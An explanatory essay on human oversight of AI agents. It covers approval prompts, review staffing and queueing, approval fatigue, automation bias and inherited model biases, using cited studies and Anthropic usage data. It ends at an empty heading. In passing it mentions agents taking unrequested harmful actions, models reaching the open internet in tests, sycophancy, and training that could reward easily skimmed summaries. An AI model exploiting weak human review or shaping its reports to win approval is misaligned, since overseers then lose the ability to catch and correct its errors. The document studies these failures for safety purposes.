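# Human oversight of AI decisions at scale, and how inherited biases spread

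## What it means to oversee an AI system's decisions

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring it, checking its results, intervening while it works, or overruling it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term in roughly this sense. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system and to disregard or reverse its output.

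For a long time, overseeing an AI system meant checking a single output. For example, a program gave a loan applicant a risk score, and a bank employee judged whether the score was right. Companies now give whole tasks to AI agents, which take many steps on their own, and some of those steps change things in the world before anyone has seen a result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than a hundred contributors from thirteen countries, dates the sharp rise in the use of agents to 2025.

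### What an agent is

An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or making purchases. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adds that the model itself decides how to reach the user's goal instead of following a fixed script. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts agents with older software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". The programmer of an ordinary refund system writes every branch in advance, so an inspector can read the branches before the system handles its first customer. An agent receives its goal in plain language and works out its steps while it runs, so an inspector has no list of steps to read beforehand.

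An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. A model alone cannot open an order or pay out money. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the surrounding software, or *harness*, which turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model as new text. The model then uses the results to plan its next step, forming a loop. Each step the agent takes through a tool is an *action*, or tool call. The *transcript* is the full record of the instructions, messages, actions and results in the agent's work on a task.

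Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" to describe patterns of output, without implying human-like understanding. Similarly, a *decision* is any point at which the model's output determines which of several courses the work takes.

### One refund, followed through

Suppose that an online shop for kitchen goods uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent's instructions include the shop's refund policy, and its tools reach the order database, the customer records, the payment system and the shop's email. A customer named Anna Novak writes that her blender arrived with a cracked jug. She attaches a photograph and asks for her money back. The agent might then take seven actions:

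1. It searches the orders for "A. Novak" and finds two customers of that name, both of whom bought the blender. It picks the more recent order.
2. It opens the photograph. The crack could be the work of a courier or of a kitchen floor, and the agent accepts the customer's account.
3. It looks up the delivery date, which was 33 days ago. The policy allows returns for 30 days but sets no limit for damage in transit, so the agent applies the exception.
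4. It opens the customer record and finds three refunds in the past year. The policy has no rule about this, and the agent goes ahead.
5. It pays the full $89 back to the card on file, although a new jug would have cost the shop less.
6. It adds a "frequent returns" flag to the customer record.
7. It emails a confirmation to the address that the request came from, with the invoice attached.

The first four actions only read information, and the last three change something. Each of the seven contains at least one decision. The agent also made decisions that left no action behind, such as not asking for a second photograph or not asking an employee which Novak was meant. In a similar case from Anthropic, an agent filing travel receipts finds a hotel charge above the nightly cap and must decide whether to continue or to pause and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy.

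Now suppose the agent picked the wrong Novak at the start. It sends the money to the card of a customer who never wrote in, flags that customer's record, and emails Anna Novak an invoice with that customer's home address on it. The flag is reversible because an employee can delete it, but the email is irreversible because nobody can make Anna forget the address.

### Before, during and after

A person can oversee an agent's work before it acts, while it is working, and afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) sorts software developers' oversight in much the same way, but divides the first stage into setting limits for the agent and drawing up a plan with it. The common phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish between these stages. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that the human may be approving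 a plan, confirming a payment, watching a stream of activity or investigating an incident, and that these give very different protection.

Approval comes before an action runs. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the steps: the software pauses the action, shows a reviewer the context, records the answer and resumes the work accordingly. The request the reviewer sees is called an *approval prompt*. Users can often choose which actions need one. In Anthropic's products, they can set each kind of action to run freely, wait for approval or stay blocked, so an agent may read a calendar but must ask before sending an invitation.

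Of the three points, only approval can prevent both of the shop's mistakes. A reviewer who opens the attachment and compares the addresses will refuse the email. But much depends on what the prompt shows. "Refund $89 to A. Novak for a damaged blender?" looks right whichever Novak the agent picked, because the mistake happened four actions earlier. Approving a whole plan in advance spares the user repeated prompts, but it would not have helped here either. The plan to find the order, check the damage, refund and confirm was sound, and the agent went wrong in carrying it out.

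Waiting for approval also delays the work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes reducing the delay by pausing only the steps that depend on the held action, while the agent continues with the rest. The agent must still ask before it takes an irreversible step, because asking afterwards is what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls "notification rather than control".

Watching means following the actions as they happen, with the power to pause, redirect or stop the agent. How much this can prevent depends on the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm. An employee who notices the two Novaks at the first action can stop the work before the email goes out, but one who notices only when the email appears on the screen is too late. The agent may take only a few seconds to get from that first action to the email, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that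 agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them.

Stopping an agent does not undo its earlier effects. A flag it put on a record, for example, stays there until someone removes it. For this reason, the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts reversal, along with pausing and stopping, as part of interrupting an agent, and says the controls should be placed where the agent cannot tamper with them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more doubtful, saying that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail for agents that act irreversibly or in unfamiliar situations.

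Review happens after the work is done, so it doesn't delay anything, and the reviewer can read the whole transcript, including the first search with its two results. The transcript matters because the final output, a polite email about a completed refund, reveals little. A reviewer with the authority to change the record can correct the flag, but no reviewer can recall the email. The shop can apologise, warn the other customer and change its procedure, but these steps only help with later cases.

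Even when an action is reversible, reversing it may not undo all its consequences. If the flag stood for a month, and an employee refused the other customer's next return because of it, deleting the flag restores the record but does not undo the refusal.

Designers can move some actions from one class to the other. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and recycle bins to final steps wherever possible. If the shop's system held each outgoing email for an hour, a person could catch the wrong invoice through either watching or review, but every customer would get a slower answer.

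### Errors, dispositions and biases

So far, choosing the wrong Novak has been an isolated error. The agent might well choose correctly if it got the same request again, and the next thousand cases might include no similar mistake.

The second action is a different kind of decision. The photograph was inconclusive, and the agent accepted the customer's account. If the model does this nearly every time the evidence is unclear, it has a *disposition*, a stable tendency to decide one way in a given type of situation. That isn't necessarily a problem, since the shop may want to be generous.

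A *bias* is a disposition that shifts decisions systematically away from what they should be. The agent would be biased against a group of people if it accepted a customer's account written in fluent English but asked for more proof when the English was halting, even though the photographs were equally unclear. A tendency to give way to whoever writes the longest complaint is also a bias, although it doesn't target a demographic group. Reid and colleagues mention a related example, sycophancy: developers train models to be agreeable to users, which can leave a model disposed to agree with people who are wrong.

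The definition depends on what "should be" means, and people can reasonably disagree about that. A shop owner who is losing money may regard generosity over unclear photographs as a bias, while a consumer group may regard it as the correct reading of the law. Calling a disposition a bias means measuring it against some standard, such as a written policy, a statute or a principle of equal treatment, so an overseer has to choose the standard before looking for the bias.

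The distinction also affects what an overseer can detect. A careful reader can tell from a single transcript that the order belongs to the wrong Novak, because the email address in the request does not match the one on the order. A biased request for more proof looks reasonable by itself, because the photograph really was unclear. An overseer can see the pattern only by comparing the case with those of other customers, and deleting one flag or reopening one case does not fix the cause.

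### How a model is made and copied

That cause is seldom a rule that somebody wrote down. A language model is stored as a file of numbers, often many billions of them. Given some text, the model uses these numbers to compute a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. In the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of general text. At each point, the training software compares the model's probabilities with what actually comes next, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make that continuation more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text, and it has absorbed the assumptions of the people who wrote the training text along with their grammar and facts.

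*Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves. Developers supply examples of good answers, have people or other models rate the model's answers, or reward it for completing tasks. In each case the software again adjusts the numbers to make the favoured kind of response more probable. The effect is hard to confine to the cases in the training material. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives the example of a model that learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does not serve the person. It suggests that the model might generalise from this rule and put protecting itself from blame ahead of meeting people's needs. It also acknowledges that training may give a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values that nobody intended. A bias that comes from the text, the ratings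 or another model is called an *inherited bias*.

The developer then deploys the system by freezing the numbers and loading the same file onto many servers. In a statement that Willison (2024) reprinted, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that the file never changes once a server has loaded it, and that every server runs the same file with the same software. Each customer's request starts a separate running copy, or instance, with its own transcript. The shop can run one instance or four hundred. All of them use the same numbers, though none has access to another's cases.

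P(refuse | x) is the probability that the model refuses a refund when the transcript so far reads x. It depends on x and on the numbers in the file, so for any given x it is the same in every copy. Two copies may still answer the same request differently, because the software usually picks each next piece of text partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities. But if one copy is too likely to refuse requests in halting English, every copy is. The shop can change x by rewriting its instructions, which sometimes helps, but only further training changes the numbers.

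In a shop with fifty human clerks, some are suspicious and others are soft-hearted, so their misjudgements partly offset each other. Reid and colleagues see no parallel in a workforce of independently minded employees for a flaw that every instance of an agent repeats. Competing shops may also have the same flaw if they built their agents on the same model.

Anyone who wants to oversee agents therefore has two problems. The first is that the number of decisions people can review grows with the number of reviewers, while the number of decisions agents make grows with computing power, and a company can start a hundred more instances far sooner than it can train a hundred more reviewers. Foster accepts that one person may be able to supervise a single agent in detail, but not hundreds. The second problem is that the unreviewed decisions are not independent. They come from copies of one model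 with the same dispositions, so a bias that goes unnoticed in one case is probably at work in every similar case.

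## How many decisions people can review

Four quantities determine how many people a company needs to review its agents' actions:

reviewers = actions per day × share reviewed × time per review ÷ working time per reviewer

The daily hours of review needed equal the number of agents, times the actions each takes per day, times the time a person spends reviewing each action. Dividing that total by the hours one person can review in a day gives the number of reviewers needed. For example, if a company has 1,000 agents that each take 500 actions a day, and a person spends 30 seconds on each action, reviewing all 500,000 actions takes about 4,167 hours. If each reviewer has six effective hours a day after breaks, meetings and training, the company needs about 694 reviewers, or more than two for every three agents.

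The 30-second figure is an assumption, and there is little field evidence to replace it. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

A company can cut review costs most easily by reviewing a smaller share of actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents take 500,000 actions a day could review only the 4,000 irreversible ones, which would take about six reviewers.

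That result depends heavily on what the agents do. In the refund example, one action in seven, the email to the customer, was irreversible. A thousand agents doing that work would need about 99 reviewers for their irreversible actions alone. If people review only 0.8% of actions, nobody looks at the other 496,000 a day, which would include the "frequent returns" flag on the wrong customer's record.

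A company also can't determine what share of an agent's decisions people should review from the agent's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review 39.2% of the time and the other 29.6%. At those rates, the thousand agents would need 272 or 206 reviewers, respectively.

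### Why a queue forms

The figure of 694 also assumes that a new action arrives exactly when a reviewer finishes the last one. Real requests come in clusters, so some wait. Let λ be the average number of cases that arrive per hour and μ the average number that one reviewer can clear. If cases arrive at random and review times follow the exponential distribution, which is the textbook assumption, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours. For a reviewer who takes 30 seconds per case, and so clears 120 an hour, the formula gives:

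| Cases arriving per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 96 | 80% | 2.5 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 118.8 | 99% | 50 minutes |

Between the last two rows, the workload rises by a tenth and the delay rises tenfold, because the reviewer has less spare capacity to clear a backlog. At 108 cases an hour, the reviewer can handle 12 more, so a chance cluster of ten extra cases takes about 50 minutes to work off. At 118.8, the reviewer can handle only 1.2 more an hour, and the same cluster takes more than eight hours. If arrivals reach 120 an hour, the queue grows without limit. The company with 694 reviewers is already at that point, and would need about 772 to keep them busy only 90% of the time.

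Waits grow longer still when some cases take much more time to review than others. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an organisation in which AI produces drafts with almost no human effort, but a person must check each draft and some come back as rework. Sending more tasks to the AI changes both the average time a task takes and how much that time varies, and the variation alone affects the wait. Suppose most approvals take a few seconds and a few take many minutes, so that the standard deviation of the review time is twice the average. At 108 cases an hour, the average time to a decision then rises from 5 minutes to nearly 12, although the reviewer does no more work in total.

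Reviewers who share a queue decide cases sooner on average, because a case waits only when all of them are busy. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed architecture for controlling agents, gives the formula for several reviewers. For the six people who handle 4,000 irreversible actions during their six working hours, the average time to a decision is about 84 seconds, compared with nearly seven minutes if each person had a separate queue. An action that an agent proposes at midnight still waits until morning unless the company staffs a night shift.

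### What waiting costs

An agent is useful mainly because it works fast and without supervision, and requiring approval makes it slower and less independent. The refund agent needs only seconds for its seven actions. If it takes them one after another and each waits five minutes for approval, Anna Novak's refund takes 35 minutes. At 50 minutes per action, the refund takes nearly six hours, longer than a clerk would need to do the whole job by hand. *Regulating AI Agents* argues more generally that the cost of oversight can undermine the reason for deploying an agent. In *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which also models human review as a queue, each additional waiting case costs at least as much as the one before, through missed service deadlines and lost customers.

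According to The Decoder, Claude writes more than 90% of the code at Anthropic, and human code review has become the bottleneck.

A review can also come too late to matter. According to Besanson, this happens when the expected wait is longer than the time within which someone can still undo the action at tolerable cost. Besanson proposes refusing any action that no reviewer reaches in time. In one example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager, and the system denies it if nobody has answered.

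Individual waits vary widely, so some cases miss the ten-minute limit even when the average is well below it. In the one-reviewer queue, about 14% of cases take longer than ten minutes when the average is five, and about 82% do when the average is fifty. Refusing late cases blocks the bad orders among them and shortens the queue for the rest, but it also blocks good orders, and nobody has reviewed either kind.

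### How people oversee agents in practice

A study Anthropic published in February 2026 found that people don't review everything AI agents do in ordinary use. It draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies' software use Claude, and on sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude labelled the tool calls, classifying 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% as having a human in the loop in some way.

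The 73% figure counts actions with any apparent human involvement, not only those that a person approved. When Anthropic's researchers checked some labels by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none, so they treat the involvement figures as upper bounds.

Human involvement also appeared to fall as tasks became more complex, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

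The Claude Code sessions support the second explanation. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

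That reading is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the figures. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and the rise in automatic approval may partly reflect people changing a default they never liked. Users also interrupt for reasons other than safety. In Anthropic's classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

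Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. About 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% were to ask for approval or confirmation. These questions save human attention if they come at the right moments, but the study did not establish that they do.

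These data come from one provider and cover a few months from late 2025 to early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and some of the riskiest calls were probably tests. The sample consists of single calls, so agents that take many steps count for more than agents that finish quickly. The 0.8% figure is therefore a poor guide for a company whose agents mostly send emails or move money.

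Agents have become more common since then. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026) covers OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. Agents accounted for 79% of the text it processed in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. That figure overstates agents' share of decisions, because an agent's model usually rereads a growing transcript at every step. But the platform handled 209 billion requests over those twelve months. If one request in ten led to an action, reviewing each action for 30 seconds would take about 80,000 people working full time.

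### What thirty seconds leaves out

A reviewer can judge an action in 30 seconds only if the reasons for and against it are visible in the prompt. Often those reasons appear much earlier in the transcript, as the choice of the wrong Novak did.

Suppose that each task takes 50 actions and that every approval prompt goes to the next free reviewer. On average, the reviewer has 24.5 earlier actions to read first. Even at five seconds each, a review takes about 150 seconds instead of 30, and the company needs about 3,500 reviewers instead of 694. It could avoid this rereading by assigning one reviewer to each task, but then prompts would have to wait for that reviewer even when others were free.

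Reading whole transcripts afterwards is no easier at the scale of a large developer. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for security tests in which its models had reached the open internet, and found four. At one minute per transcript, a person working six hours a day, 220 days a year, would need about 6,000 years to read them all once, so a search like this has to rely on software.

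Human reviewers also cannot read some transcripts. The refund agent's transcript contains names, addresses and photographs from people's kitchens, and a business may not want its AI provider to read this. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep the customer's data. In the autonomy study, privacy restrictions similarly prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying records to check Claude's labels.

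Even a provider with permission to read everything would see only part of a customer's system. Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which API requests belong to the same piece of work, so it can see a payment but can't trace the search that led to it. It also can't see whether an employee checks the result later, or whether a trade the agent orders takes place. The customer can see those things but knows little about how the same model behaves for other customers. A developer sees more when agents work on its own systems, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish figures on how well they oversee those agents.

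### Review in name only

An organisation that must have people review its decisions, but does not want to pay for the work, can have them sign without reading. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, had done this for years. Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna had a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness, and a program called PXDX flagged claims that did not match. Former employees said its doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One described clicking through 50 in ten seconds.

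Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims. Cigna said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings and that it was incorrect that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to explain further. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members later sued in California, arguing that the company had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that the state requires.

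At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. A later investigation by the same outlets, republished by the doctors' association PNHP, found that Cigna allowed its doctors four minutes for a different task, deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, and that they complained this was too short to do the job well. At four minutes each, the denials would have taken 20,000 hours, which by the staffing formula is about 83 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

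PXDX was a fixed list of rules, much simpler than an AI agent. A doctor signed every denial, so the records would have shown a human in the loop for 100% of them, but the time per review exposed the practice. An overseer of AI agents who knows only what share of actions people approved likewise cannot tell whether they reviewed those actions carefully or just clicked. Appeals were a weak substitute for careful review, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who did, a physician, waited seven months before an outside reviewer found that his $350 blood test had been necessary.

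### Intervening instead of approving

Anthropic argues that overseers do not need to approve every action. It says effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and that rules requiring approval of each step would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. *Agent-Native Applications* also recommends letting routine work proceed within declared limits, partly because people review less well when requests are frequent or rushed.

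A person who acts only on trouble can cover many more agents than one who answers every prompt, but only if they notice the trouble while there is still time to act. Someone who watches 100 agents in turn, for 30 seconds each, returns to any one of them every 50 minutes. In that time, an agent can finish a refund, send the email and start on hundreds of other cases. The person therefore needs some kind of alarm to direct their attention, and can intervene in time only if the alarm detects the trouble early enough.

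People may miss errors even when they review the right agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in its work but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of tests that would have exposed the particular fault. Code is also easier to check than work in some other fields. As Anthropic acknowledges, people can run software and compare versions before releasing it, but in law, medicine or finance, checking a result may take as much expertise as producing it.

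Biased decisions are even harder to notice because each one can look reasonable by itself. Relying on the agent to ask for clarification may not help, because a model can be consistently wrong about a type of case without registering any uncertainty.

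## What happens to a reviewer's attention

The staffing figures assume that a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on an action uses that time to check it. People often don't, even when they have the time, the authority and the knowledge to catch a mistake.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action would work for more than eight hours, on average, to reach a harmful one. A colleague who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, and on many days the two would get the same results.

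Checking also costs effort every time and pays off only rarely. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, q the probability that a careful check reveals the harm, L the loss if the action goes ahead, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if:

p × q × L > c

For the $89 refund, with p at 0.001 and q at 0.5, a check saves the shop an average of about 4 cents, but 30 seconds of a clerk's time costs 20 cents at $24 an hour. If the agent instead proposes to delete a database whose loss would cost $100,000, the same check saves an average of $50.

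A clerk sees hundreds of refunds for every such deletion, so refunds shape the clerk's habits. Approving lets the work continue, while refusing means reading, explaining and waiting. After several hundred approvals with no bad result, the clerk clicks approve before reading the request. Mitchell and colleagues explain this with dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, automatic judgement from slow deliberation. Routine decisions favour quick judgement, and people don't easily switch to deliberation in the middle of a task. To treat the deletion differently, the clerk must first notice that it is different, which already takes some attention.

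### Four causes of a careless approval

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more approval prompts, so fewer prompts or a break should relieve it.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect even the first case of the morning. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that researchers documented it in aviation long before language models existed. Suppose a clerk reads the agent's verdict, "damaged in transit", and then opens Anna Novak's photograph. The clerk looks for signs of a rough delivery and finds them, although a fall in the kitchen would explain the crack equally well. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect called anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. It is not obvious that rest reduces either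 effect.

The *rare-target effect* is people's tendency to miss targets much more often when the targets seldom appear. It comes from research on visual search, in which people look for something specific, such as a letter T among Ls. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. Expertise does not remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers at the low rate of ordinary screening, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and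 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Boredom may be part of the explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T in 1,420 displays each. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in missed targets between the groups. Harmful actions are also rare targets in approval prompts, but reading a command differs from scanning a picture, so the study's percentages don't carry over.

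*Loss of skill* develops more slowly. Lisanne Bainbridge described it in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument: as an automated system becomes more capable, its operator's skills and knowledge of the current situation decline, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to make a very small change, such as a font size, because an agent had written the code. There is less evidence of lasting decline. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing essays differs from reviewing an agent's work.

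### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment that compared how people and software handled the same dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

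The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode uses a classifier, an AI model that checks each action in place of the user, and it blocked the same commands 937 times, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
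|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that some commands looked harmless to both.

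About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it. After 50 or more prompts, only about 5% did, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may contain more careless testers.

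With this many testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. How well the figure applies to ordinary work is much less certain. The testers were working on someone else's code and had nothing to lose if it broke, so developers protecting their own projects may read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, the commands were clearly dangerous, and every session contained one. In real work, dangerous commands are often subtler and much rarer, which should make people miss more of them.

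Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several of its plans. The published results don't include how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic designed the classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions, so a test of clearly dangerous commands suits it well. A refund to the wrong customer would not look dangerous in the same way. The experiment supports the claim that people are poor at catching dangerous commands through approval prompts, but it doesn't show that a classifier would catch the other mistakes a reviewer is there to find.

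### What people approve in ordinary use

In real use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone does not show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the proposed actions were fine.

Anthropic compares users' 3% rejection rate for commands with their 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude presents for approval. People evidently push back when a question seems worth their attention. But they may also reject a plan simply because they want something else built, whereas most commands leave little to disagree about. The gap therefore reflects differences in both users' attention and what they have to decide.

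Users' settings are clearer evidence that many people want the prompts to stop. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without a classifier, these users may realistically have no check at all.

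Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This agrees with the experiment, although users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A person who reviews only a few important actions may well be more attentive than the testers were, but the experiment didn't test that.

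### How developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, and their findings help explain what people do when they can't check everything. Most of them rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks that finished quickly, so a glance or a review at the end seemed enough. Those who noticed trouble during a run often relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long running time. One developer found that redirecting an agent did not get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

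At the final review, the developers used several shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. A reviewer who did this at the kitchen shop would miss the refund to the wrong Novak, because the plan was sound. Others relied on passing tests instead of reading the code. Tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for, though one developer argued that good enough tests would make reading the code unnecessary. Many also skimmed lists of changes and the agent's explanations, looking for anything odd.

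Developers tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers agreed, although agreement is weak evidence of correctness if both agents run on the same model.

Developers reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One whose code fed into a larger system read and approved every line, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Even careful developers had to review everything again after each fix, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard shortcuts in reviewing as necessary adaptations, not laziness.

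The study covered only 17 developers, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. In interviews, people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Because the tasks were short, the findings may also understate how hard it is to supervise agents that work for hours.

### How agent design wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user trying to finish a task must also act as the agent's safety inspector. The agent outpaces the user and keeps interrupting with requests for approval, so the user approves them quickly. The agent also does the work that would have kept the user's judgement in practice, so the user's later checks are worse.

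Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train later versions to get more of them. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training will favour such summaries, which make careful review even less likely. This is plausible given how developers train models, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

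Some remedies slow the reviewer down at important moments. The software might ask for the reviewer's own decision before revealing the agent's, or ask what assumption an approval depends on. Others reduce the number of decisions by letting the agent act freely within set limits, or by presenting a finished batch of related actions together. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They can also separate reviewing from production, so that nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving.

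Slowing reviewers down means hiring more of them. If each review took two minutes instead of 30 seconds, the company with 1,000 agents would need about 2,800 reviewers instead of 694. Extra questions are practical only if the company also sharply cuts the number of decisions. Users may also resist these questions. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

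Another proposal is to measure the reviewers. A company can watch for falling review times, or plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may game the measures. For example, if an employer tracks time per case, a reviewer can leave a prompt open before clicking.

There is some experimental evidence that planting errors helps reviewers catch real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays with known targets and told the students afterwards where the target was, the students found more of the targets in the original 250. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone. But the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets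 matched the real ones. If the shop plants emails to wrong addresses, its clerks will probably get better at spotting wrong addresses, but not at noticing that customers with halting English have to supply more proof.

Becker and colleagues also list measures that failed to remove the rare-target effect in earlier experiments, including forcing a delay before answering and showing searchers which parts of the display they had not looked at. This is a reason to test Mitchell and colleagues' remedies separately before relying on them, especially those that only add time. Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

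### What the law presumes

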